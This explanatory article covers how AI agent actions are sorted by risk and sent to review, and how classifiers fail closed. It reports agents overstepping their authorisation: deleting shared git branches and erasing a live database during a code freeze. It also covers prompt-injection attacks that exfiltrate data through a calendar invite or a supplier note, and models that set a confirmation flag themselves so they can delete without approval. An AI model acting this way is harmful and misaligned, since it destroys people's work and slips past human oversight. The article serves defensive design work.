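# Fail-closed risk classification: deciding which AI agent actions need heavy review

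## What does it mean for risk classification to fail closed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on its surroundings as well as producing text. Agent actions include running shell commands, editing files and sending messages. An agent can take thousands of actions over a long task, far more than anyone can check carefully, so the people who run agents sort the actions by risk. A risk classifier is software that assigns each action a risk class, such as low, medium or high, which determines how much review the action gets. Low-risk actions go ahead, while others set off a trigger, which is a rule or a model output that sends the action to review. Escalation means passing the decision to a more careful reviewer, human or automated. Heavy review is a check that holds the action until a person or a slower, more thorough model has examined it.

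Sometimes a system cannot classify an action's risk, for example because nobody wrote a rule for the tool the agent is using or because the classifier has crashed. The system fails closed if it then treats the action as high-risk, and fails open if it lets the action proceed. It will do one or the other even if its designers never considered the question.

### A request to clean up branches

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode had become the standard setting on most of the company's plans, so for many users a classifier now makes decisions that they used to make themselves.

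*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, that will serve as an example throughout. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project in git, the program in which most programmers keep the history of their code. A local branch sits on one person's machine, while a remote branch sits on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

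Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. An agent may also issue the same command for other reasons. It may misjudge the blast radius (how much damage the action could do) and mistake a colleague's branch for its own. It may be following instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or it may have a goal of its own. The defence in every case is to block the action, so the classifier does not have to work out the agent's motive first.

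The check has to sit outside the agent. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent software, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The user had repeatedly told the agent that the code was frozen. But the freeze existed only as words in the conversation, which the model could ignore, and the software had no check that would reject the command.

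### Four possible responses

Suppose the delete command has just reached the classifier. The simplest response is to allow it. If that is wrong, colleagues lose work, and they may not find out until they next look for the branch, long after the agent has reported that the clean-up is done.

The classifier could instead send the deletion to a person for approval. If the user wanted the deletion, this interrupts someone and leaves the agent idle until they answer. Approval prevents an unwanted deletion only if the person reads the command first, and people who see many such prompts read them less closely. Somebody also has to be available to respond.

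A denial that ends the session protects the branches immediately, but it also stops the work when the action was fine. A user who starts a four-hour task and comes back to find that it stopped after ten minutes over a harmless command has lost the afternoon, and will be tempted to turn the check off.

Auto mode mostly uses the remaining option, which Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. The classifier refuses the command, returns its reason to the agent, and instructs it to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In the branch case, the agent might delete only local branches, or list the remote ones and let the user choose. A mistaken refusal then usually leads to just one retry. But every retry is a new action that the classifier can misjudge, and an agent that keeps trying gets several attempts. Anthropic's system therefore stops the agent after three denials in a row, or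 twenty in a session, and asks the user how to proceed. If there is no user interface for asking, it ends the process.

### False alarms and misses

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe action that it blocks or sends to review. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous action that it lets through.

| | Safe action: the user did want the remote branches deleted | Dangerous action: the user meant only the local branches |
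|---|---|---|
| **The command runs** | Correct pass | Miss: colleagues lose work |
| **The classifier blocks it or sends it to review** | False alarm: a retry, a delay or an interruption | Correct stop |

The command is identical in both columns, but the user's intention differs, and the classifier can only infer that intention from what the user wrote. Anthropic resolves this doubt conservatively, by treating anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. So "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, even though some users who type those words want one.

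Engineers report the two kinds of error as rates with different denominators: the false-positive rate is the share of safe actions that the classifier stops, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. For example, if an agent performed 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 20% would catch four of the dangerous actions and miss one. It would also stop about ten of the 995 safe actions. About ten of its fourteen alarms would therefore be false, despite the low false-positive rate, because dangerous actions are rare, as they are in ordinary work.

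Failing closed moves doubtful cases from the top row of the table to the bottom row. This turns some misses into correct stops and some correct passes into false alarms, but it does not make the classifier better at telling the columns apart.

### Where the principle comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for software that controls access to stored information. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows this principle denies access unless a listed condition permits it.

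Their first argument is that the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, and the default applies to those objects. In the branch example, a programmer who wants to protect remote branches might forbid git commands that contain the word "delete". But git also removes a remote branch when a user pushes an empty source to it, and that command need not contain the word. A list of permitted commands would have blocked the unfamiliar form because nobody had put it on the list.

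Their second argument is that errors in a list of permissions are more likely to be noticed, and so fixed over time, than errors in a list of prohibitions. When a list of permissions is wrong, it tends to refuse somebody who should have had access, and that person complains. An error in a list of prohibitions tends to admit somebody who should have been kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use, so the error remains.

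This argument carries over to agents less well than the first. An agent does not report a mistaken refusal to anyone. Under deny-and-continue it tries something else, and the user may see only that the task took longer or came out slightly differently. Someone has to read the log of denials for the errors to surface as Saltzer and Schroeder expected. They offered their eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

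Railway engineers built the same default into hardware. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) describes how British signalling detects whether a stretch of track is free. A current runs through the rails to a relay at the end of the section, and as long as the relay receives it, the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels divert the current from the relay, which loses power, and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a blown fuse or a stolen cable cuts the current and so also turns the signal red. The equipment cannot distinguish a fault from a train and does not need to, because it holds traffic back whenever it lacks positive evidence that the section is empty.

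The US signal regulations in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, call this the closed circuit principle, under which interrupting a normally live circuit puts whatever it controls into its "most restrictive condition". Under the same regulations, a signal arm that is more restrictive than it should be, the railway's version of a false alarm, is in a "false restrictive" position. Such errors delay passengers, but the line seldom closes altogether. Network Rail staff can usually signal some trains by hand, at reduced speed in case there is an obstruction, while technicians look for the fault.

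Even this design can fail. According to the same eCFR rules, sand, rust or grease on the rail can prevent the wheels from diverting the current. The relay then stays live with a train on the track, and the signal can show clear. A fail-closed circuit protects against missing evidence but can do little about false evidence. Risk classifiers have the same limit. Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the agent knows too little about its environment. If the classifier takes "clean up old branches" as clear permission, it detects no uncertainty, so a rule for uncertain cases doesn't apply.

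### When open is the safe position

A system is fail-safe if a breakdown does little or no harm, and fail-closed if a breakdown leaves the door shut or stops the action from running. A fail-closed system is therefore also fail-safe only when keeping the door shut or blocking the action does little or no harm. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording makes it easy to treat the two terms as synonyms, because refusing access was the safe outcome in their setting.

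A lock on a fire exit has to fail open for the people inside. Under the US workplace rules in OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys or special knowledge, and the door may not have any device that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses an emergency exit to illustrate fail-safe defaults because outsiders cannot enter through it but insiders can leave through it in an emergency. OSHA permits locking an exit from the inside only in mental, penal or correctional facilities, and then only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting everyone out.

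Blocking an agent's action can also cause harm. Stopping the branch deletion is safe because keeping old branches for another day does no harm. But stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both unusable, and blocking one that is about to shut down an overheating server could destroy the server. A cautious default is fail-safe only where waiting is harmless, and somebody has to establish that for the actions in question.

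### Three sources of uncertainty

"Unknown risk" covers at least three situations, and they call for different repairs.

An agent may take a type of action that nobody has classified. For example, someone might connect it to a new tool, and the agent might call that tool before any rule covers it. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of gap in mind. The lack of a rule doesn't indicate whether the particular call is dangerous, and a person can close the gap by reviewing the tool and assigning it a class.

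In other cases, the type of action is familiar but the classifier is uncertain about the instance. Deleting remote branches, for example, is known to be dangerous, but the classifier lacks information about what the user meant. Asking the user would provide that information, while refining the list of action types would not.

The reviewer may also be unavailable, because the classifier's server has timed out or the person who should approve a deletion is asleep. The action may be ordinary, and the program should wait, try again or find another reviewer. UT Austin's slides warn programmers never to treat "operator unavailable" as implied permission. They also warn against relying on an outdated approval. If the user approved the deletion of twelve branches and a colleague then added new work to one of them, the approval no longer matches what would be deleted, and the program should stop and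 prepare a new request.

A system can fail closed in one of these situations and open in another. For example, a team might send every unfamiliar command to review but mistakenly let commands run when the reviewing model times out.

### Raising the risk class or blocking the action

Failing closed means treating an uncertain action as high-risk, which doesn't necessarily mean forbidding it. The UT Austin slides sort actions into five tiers, each with a default control. Reading files and making local, reversible edits happen automatically. A reversible change to something shared, such as a draft proposal to alter the code, requires a notification. Sending email or releasing software requires a person to approve that exact action. Destroying data requires two people or a "break-glass" procedure, which is an emergency override with stronger identity checks and a later review. Failing closed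 moves an uncertain action to a tier with stricter controls, where it may still run within minutes if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it. If the action is blocked instead, the agent has to do without it or find a substitute.

For the branch deletion, raising the class would mean holding the command while the user looks at a list of the branches it would remove. The slides recommend that a stopped action return a compact packet with the reason for the stop, the state of the system at that moment, and a proposed next step that the program has prepared but not executed. Auto mode instead blocks first and brings in the user only after repeated denials, which takes up the agent's time rather than the user's.

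When no reviewer is available, an action raised to a higher risk class waits indefinitely. This has the same effect as blocking the action, except that the agent has no reason to look for another route. If a team leaves agents running overnight with nobody on call, every raised action stops until morning unless a slower, more thorough model does the heavy review.

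## Which features of an action should trigger heavy review?

Two facts counted against the branch deletion in Anthropic's account: nobody could undo it, and the user had not clearly asked for it. Designers of risk classifiers use both features, along with blast radius, effect on outsiders, and data sensitivity. The two actions in each row below differ in only one feature.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
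|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility** | Move a report to a recycle bin that keeps it for 30 days | Permanently delete the same report |
| **Blast radius** | Change a setting on one live server | Make the same change on 400 live servers |
| **Effect on outsiders** | Post a meeting summary where the team will read it | Post the same summary where a customer will read it |
| **Sensitivity of data** | Read the canteen menu in a shared folder | Read the payroll file in the same folder |
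| **Authorisation** | Delete a remote branch that the user named | Delete the same branch after a request for a general clean-up |

Whether an agent can undo an action often depends on somebody else's system. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and actions through other companies' software as reversible under certain conditions. An agent can cancel a hotel booking if the hotel allows it, so a classifier needs the terms of the booking as well as the command.

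Who counts as an outsider depends on where the agent runs. According to the blog of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, "external" might mean beyond the company's network or beyond the local machine. Whether an action affects outsiders still matters after the user has approved it, because a user can accept a risk to their own files but not on a customer's behalf.

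Checking data sensitivity catches actions that change nothing but access sensitive information, such as reading a bank record. For this reason, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) records data sensitivity separately from the type of action.

Authorisation differs from the other four because it depends on the conversation. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the automated reviewer records an action's risk (low to critical) and the user's authorisation (unknown to high) in separate fields, according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026). OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action without interrupting anyone if the user has sufficiently authorised it. If a user types out the names of twelve remote branches and asks the agent to delete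 them, the deletion is still as permanent but much less likely to be a mistake.

The expected harm of an action is the probability that it is a mistake multiplied by the damage the mistake would cause. Authorisation mainly affects the probability, and the other four features mainly affect the damage.

### A trigger that fires on any one condition

A common way to combine features is to send an action to review if any one of several conditions holds. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a typical version:

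Escalate if *p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or *c* > *L*.

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, *τ* is the lowest probability the team will accept, *c* is the action's cost, and *L* is the most the agent may spend without asking. Suppose *τ* is 0.8 and *L* is £50. If the agent is 95% sure it has found the right train and the ticket costs £30, the purchase meets both limits. It still goes to review if the ticket is non-refundable.

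A team could instead score each feature from 0 to 1 and average the scores. The train ticket might get 0.05 for uncertainty, 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 for cost. The average is 0.38, so the purchase would avoid heavy review if the cut-off were 0.5. Averaging lets a low price offset the fact that nobody can undo the purchase. The any-condition rule prevents this and gives the reviewer a plain reason for each stop.

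A trigger that requires review when any one condition is met can stop too many actions, since each new condition can only add to the queue. If, out of 1,000 actions, 40 have low confidence, 30 are irreversible and 10 cost too much, the trigger stops between 40 and 80 of them, depending on the overlap. Some conditions are also too broad for some agents. If every sent message counts as irreversible, an agent that answers email will need approval for every reply.

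*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a similar trigger, in which an agent hands over an action if a rule prohibits it, if it is irreversible, or if the agent cannot confidently judge it permissible. Irreversible actions need a person's confirmation even if they appear to comply with every rule. This is a sensible default for an agent that rarely does anything permanent, but an email agent needs an exception for irreversible steps that the user has specifically requested, so the rule again depends on authorisation.

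### Why confidence alone is a poor trigger

Some deployed systems use only the confidence condition. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes a support chatbot from the software company ServiceNow that estimates its confidence in identifying what the customer wants. When that confidence is below a set level, typically around 60%, the chatbot switches to a fallback procedure or passes the conversation to a human.

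Whether 60% is a good level depends on how much harm a mistake does. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) works this out for an agent that can either act or ask a human. Asking carries a loss of *a*, the human's effort. Acting carries no loss if the agent is right and a larger loss, *e*, if it is wrong. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, the expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *e*, so asking has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is below 1 − *a*/*e*.

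By this formula, a threshold of 60% is right when an error is two and a half times as bad as a question. That ratio may be about right for a misunderstood support request. If deleting a colleague's work is 200 times as bad as asking about it, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure. No single threshold suits both actions, so a trigger has to account for the possible damage as well as the agent's confidence. That confidence also has to be accurate. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises as the agent's estimates become more biased.

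*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system in which an agent can be confident about a case and still rate it as high-risk. Language-model agents play roles such as pharmacist, physician and ethicist, in three tiers. Each agent rates the risk of a case from low to critical, gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, explains its reasoning, and recommends whether to pass the case to a higher tier. It is instructed to escalate when it is unsure, and also when the case is high-risk, is complex or needs different expertise.

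Kim and colleagues then found that the last agent's median confidence was higher in cases where the system asked for human oversight than in cases where it did not. The system had rated most cases with confidence above about 0.90 as high or critical risk.

They call the pattern counterintuitive, but much of it follows from the definition of the score, which measures how sure an agent is of its risk rating. In one case, a doctor who had prescribed the wrong drugs to a woman on home dialysis wanted help wording an apology. The lower tiers rated the risk as high and the final agent rated it as critical. An agent can be very sure that a risk is high, and the surer it is, the more reason there is to involve a person. A trigger that fired only on low confidence would miss these cases.

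The evidence comes from written medical cases, so it may not fully apply to agents that run commands. It also shows which cases the system sent to people, which aren't necessarily the cases that needed human review. Six doctors rated the need for human oversight in 20 triage cases, and their average rating had moderate reliability (0.61, where 1 is perfect). For their average rating of whether the system's recommendations were appropriate, reliability was only 0.26.

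### Tool, call or session

A classifier can assign a risk class to a tool, to a single call with its arguments, or to a whole session.

Classifying the tool means giving "send email" or "delete file" a class before the agent uses it. In MCP, a tool's supplier can attach labels, called annotations, that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. A program can look up these labels instantly. But each label has to cover every use of the tool, so "delete file" gets the same class for a temporary file as for the company's accounts. This is also a problem for a tool that runs shell commands, since it can do almost anything. Suppliers can also mislabel their tools, so MCP requires programs to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

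Risk classification should take into account a call's arguments, such as the file, recipient or amount. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* says that standing approvals should each cover only a specific command, argument pattern or resource. With a standing approval, a reviewer approves a type of operation once, and later operations that match it run without further review.

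Many users grant much more than that. According to Anthropic, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had a rule that let the agent run anything through an interpreter such as Python. This is practically the same as allowing every command, and auto mode ignores such rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed all commands beginning with "python".

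Checking each call separately, however carefully, misses harm that builds up over several steps. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. An attacker who controls some of that text can therefore get an agent with all three to leak private data.

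Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare for a meeting. The agent opens the calendar invitation, which was written by an outsider and contains a hidden instruction to find the latest contract and open a web page whose address includes the contract price. The agent finds the contract in the user's email and requests the page, so whoever runs the website can now read the price in its log. The two reads and the web request each look routine. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that auto mode, by default, allows read-only web requests and blocks the sending of sensitive data to outside addresses. This request fits both descriptions, but a classifier can recognise that it sends sensitive data only if it knows where the number in the address came from.

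Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack using a malicious Google Calendar event, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. The Model Context Protocol blog concludes that risk depends on the session as a whole, because users routinely combine tools from several suppliers. For example, whether a tool for searching email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do.

A program that classifies the session records what the agent has read. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the program can require approval for any later step that might send private data out. This rule would stop the web request in the example, but an email agent would soon need approval for everything it sends, because an inbox contains both private data and messages from strangers. The program may also lose track of an instruction that the agent saves to memory and follows the next day.

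Tracking the trifecta also doesn't help when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, first assesses what untrusted content a proposed agent reads, and puts the agent-specific risk near zero if it reads none. That understates the risk from overeager agents. The branch deletion required no planted text and leaked no data, and only a check on the call itself would have caught it. A session record is better used to raise the risk class of later calls than to replace the check on each one.

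### How well a model can label tools

Every tool needs labels, including those an agent discovers while it works. Yan tested whether a language model could assign them. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120 for people to label, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three annotators independently labeled each tool from its name, description and list of inputs. Their agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for data sensitivity and effects on others, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This suggests that people who share a set of definitions can apply these features consistently.

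Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the instructions for Claude Sonnet 5, then froze them and tested the model on the other 100. A tool can have several action labels, for instance if it both creates and sends an invoice. The model matched the annotators' main label for 90.0% of the tools and their full set of labels for 69.0%. It agreed with them about data sensitivity for 77.8% and about effects on others for 86.9%.

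To test the practical effect of these errors, Yan simulated a rule forbidding each category of action. With the model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending labels with confidence below 0.6 to the user made little difference. It affected only three of the 120 tools, cutting misses from 14% to 11% and raising unnecessary stops from 4% to 7%. Most of the dangerous errors came with high confidence, so a confidence trigger could not catch them.

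The model also labeled hard cases inconsistently. Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of the tools received different action labels across runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time.

Everyday tools would probably produce fewer errors, since Yan chose many of the test tools for their difficulty. But the test was lenient in other respects. The annotators and the model read the same descriptions, nobody ran the tools to see what they did, and Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive. A correct label also leaves the arguments of each call unchecked. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

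AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a language model's rating as an optional input that the rules re-check, because text from an attacker could cause the model to rate a request as low-risk. But simple rules can be much worse at labeling tools. Keyword matching reproduced the annotators' full set of labels for 43.3% of the 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. In Yan's program, the model labels a tool when the agent first discovers it, and fixed rules apply the stored labels whenever the agent calls it. A team could have a person check the labels before the rules use them, at least for tools that can delete, pay or send.

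### Two ways of turning features into levels of review

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions go ahead, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. Either condition is enough, so even a trivial action needs approval if nobody can undo it.

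Partnership on AI uses three factors to decide how much real-time monitoring an agent needs. Two of them, stakes and reversibility, roughly match Amazon's criteria. The third is affordances, or what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses and chains its own tools, keeps memories across sessions and plans at length needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow with fixed tools.

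Amazon's tiers determine what happens to a particular action, and a program can enforce them before the action runs, while Partnership on AI's factors help a team decide how closely to watch an agent. The affordances factor also covers some of the session-level risk that Amazon's tiers miss, since an agent that picks its own tools can assemble the lethal trifecta without anyone planning it.

The schemes can also disagree about the same action. The baseline in AWS's guidance on critical decisions lets read-only operations proceed without review, but Partnership on AI counts access to sensitive personal and financial data as high-stakes. An agent that opens a customer's bank statement would therefore pass under the first scheme and need strong controls under the second. AWS's own guidance is also inconsistent in places. Its critical-decisions baseline requires one reviewer's approval for low-risk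 writes, but its three-tier scheme would let them through if they were reversible. A team that adopts the tiers has to settle such cases itself, and should add authorisation, which neither scheme lists among its main criteria.

### A lighter check for the wrong kind of change

Any tiered scheme deliberately gives some actions light checks, so it matters which property is used to select them. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had two levels of checking for changes to its protection software, Falcon. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

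CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release processes. New versions of the program went through automated and manual tests, then a staged release that began inside the company and moved on to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which tells the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, was configuration data, not code. An automated validator checked each of these updates, and the company then sent it out without a staged release.

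On 19 July, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of update listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program had never read it. The new update required a specific value there. The validator checked the update as if all 21 inputs would be supplied, and passed it. The program then read past the end of its data and crashed.

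Configuration updates received lighter checks than code changes because of their form, even though they reached the same machines and could crash them just as badly. Both belonged in the same class by blast radius. A classifier that sends an agent's code edits for review but lets its configuration edits through relies on the same assumption, that the form of a change indicates its risk.

Heavier testing alone might not have prevented the outage, because the mismatch between 20 and 21 fields was in the program itself, which had passed the full set of tests months earlier. A staged release would have limited the damage by exposing the fault on a small group of machines first, and the root-cause analysis concludes that every such update should have one. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for these updates and given customers control over when they install them.

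The outage also shows why a classifier should not treat an action as reversible just because an undo command exists. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not restart the computers that had already crashed. The number of Windows machines connecting to Falcon did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

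## What should happen when the risk is unknown?

A trigger needs values for the features it checks, and sometimes nobody has supplied them. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks an agent to clean up duplicate entries in the supporter database. The agent uses a tool the charity connected yesterday and calls `merge_donors(keep=1042, remove=1187)` to combine two donors' records into one. This is routine cleanup if both records belong to the same person, but if they belong to a father and son with the same name, the charity loses track of who gave what and may be unable to separate the records again.

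### Default rules for one call

No rule mentions `merge_donors`, so the system first needs a default for unlisted actions. The strictest default is to refuse them. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. A call runs only if the policy allows it. The engine would probably allow the merge if the task were to clean up duplicates, and block it if the task were to write thank-you letters. The engine reports each refusal to the agent, because asking the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto them.

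Yan's permission program, which applies a user's own "allow", "ask" and "never" rules, asks the user whenever no rule covers a call. Asking suits the merge better because the treasurer can find out whether the two donors are one person, while the agent has no obvious safer substitute to try.

Some systems let unlisted actions through. The safety program in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks each action against 170 rules and 42 patterns of risky text, and allows it if nothing matches. Yang chose this default deliberately, but teams can change it to require review. Allowing unmatched actions spares users a prompt every time the agent lists a folder. But the program would probably also allow the merge, since most of its rules concern things like shell commands, cloud accounts and stored passwords.

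An action can match two rules. The charity allows edits to donor records but wants the agent to ask before deleting anything, and merging records does both. In Yan's program the most restrictive rule applies, so the treasurer gets a prompt. *Agentao* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in layers: the program denies some operations before it checks ordinary rules, and a broad permission should not override a restriction set for one task. If the treasurer had frozen the records for an audit, that restriction would block the merge.

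One drawback of the strictest-rule default is that a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad restriction. If the charity wants the agent to delete test records freely, adding a rule that allows it has no effect. The charity has to rewrite the broad rule to exclude test records.

The check itself can also go wrong. The classifier might label the merge an edit with 0.55 confidence, below Yan's cut-off of 0.6. It might return "combine", which isn't a permitted label, or its server might not respond. Yan's program asks the user in all three cases. AgentTrust sends an action to review if its judging model is unreachable or returns something unreadable, and records a confidence of 0.3, the lowest value the program can produce. Yang wrote five automated tests for such failures, which is sensible because error-handling code seldom runs in ordinary use and a mistake in it can go unnoticed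 for a long time.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) makes the opposite choice. Its gates are small programs that check a tool call against a written policy. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call go ahead, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. This is reasonable for an extra check on reversible actions, but it would be a poor choice for the merge. Any input that reliably crashes a gate would also get through every time.

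Whichever default a team picks has to take effect before the tool runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes pre-action denial, which prevents the action, from post-action denial, which lets the tool run and then withholds the result. Post-action denial is too late if the tool merges two records, because hiding the result from the agent does not undo the merge.

### Worst-case defaults in the Model Context Protocol

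MCP lets suppliers label their tools, and the labels have cautious defaults. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a program should read a missing label as follows.

| Label | Question it answers | Default | What a program assumes about an unlabelled `merge_donors` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | False | It changes data |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to adding to it? | True | It can destroy data |
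| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | False | A retry could do further harm |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | True | Its output may contain a stranger's text |

A program that followed these defaults would ask the treasurer before the merge, avoid retrying it automatically, and treat whatever came back with suspicion.

A server (the program that supplies the tools) can mislabel its tools, so during the original review of the proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a program could use a label that it couldn't trust. Model Context Protocol's official documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says that programs should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers. This rule is stricter than necessary for labels that raise the risk class, since a false "destructive" label only adds a prompt, while a false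 "read-only" label removes one. A program can therefore safely use an untrusted server's label to raise an action's risk class, but shouldn't use it to lower the class. In practice, the blog reports, most programs treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

The same blog concedes that many servers ship without labels and that programs vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's own machine. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no labels. Of these servers, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that only 26.0% were unlabelled. But 45% of the surveyed tools came from a single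 publisher that fills in all four labels on everything. Among the rest, 47.2% had no labels.

The defaults therefore apply to about half of all tools, and most programs ignore them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source programs that run agents (25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents). By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call, and in 39 a "destructive" label changed nothing.

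Yao and colleagues then paired the 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, brought this down to 47.5%. If every application followed MCP's default and asked for approval unless a tool was labeled safe, the share would fall to 5.4%, made up of destructive tools mislabeled as safe. Users would also see many more prompts. Among harmless tools that an automatic filter had flagged as possibly destructive, the share that triggers a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These are shares of application-tool pairs, so they don't show how many prompts a user would see in a day.

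A server can also send the application a question to relay to the user. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that do this by default before a destructive action. If the application cannot relay the question, 38 of them refuse to run, 30 go ahead, and the other 100 accept a confirmation flag, which the model can set without asking anyone. In a test, the researchers planted an instruction to delete a note, without mentioning the flag. Models attempted the deletion 169 times, and in 127 of those attempts they set the flag and deleted the note.

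Making the servers fail closed would not be a good solution on its own. If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer from the user, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs with applications would be refused. Across all 41 programs, 14.4% of pairs would be refused even though the user had already approved the action, because the server cannot detect approval given in the application. Yao and colleagues suggest letting an application declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

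### Keeping "unknown" apart from "violation"

A program that blocks everything it cannot clear may record violations and unknown cases in the same way. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using three verdicts: allowed, violation and unknown.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The monitor records which files were used to make others, so it can trace the report back to the raw rows and return "violation". If the record has a gap, for example because one tool did not log what it read,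 the monitor returns "unknown".

Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 cases that broke the user's rules and 120 that did not.

| | Violation | Unknown | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases that broke the rules** | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| **Cases that did not** | 5 | 2 | 113 |

Letting the unknown cases through would have raised the misses from 7 to 13. Failing closed blocked them and added only two false alarms to the existing five. When the researchers removed part of the monitor's record, blocking unknown cases cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% when the record was complete. Half of the test cases broke the rules. Far fewer do in ordinary work, so a larger share of the unknown cases there would be harmless.

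The monitor's gate blocked both violations and unknowns, so having a separate verdict for unknowns didn't change which actions ran, but it does affect what should happen next. An agent that learns its report contains forbidden rows should rebuild the report. If a log entry is missing, rebuilding the report is wasted effort, and someone should restore the log or look at the file. Hossain and colleagues propose sending unknown cases to a person with a statement of what evidence is missing.

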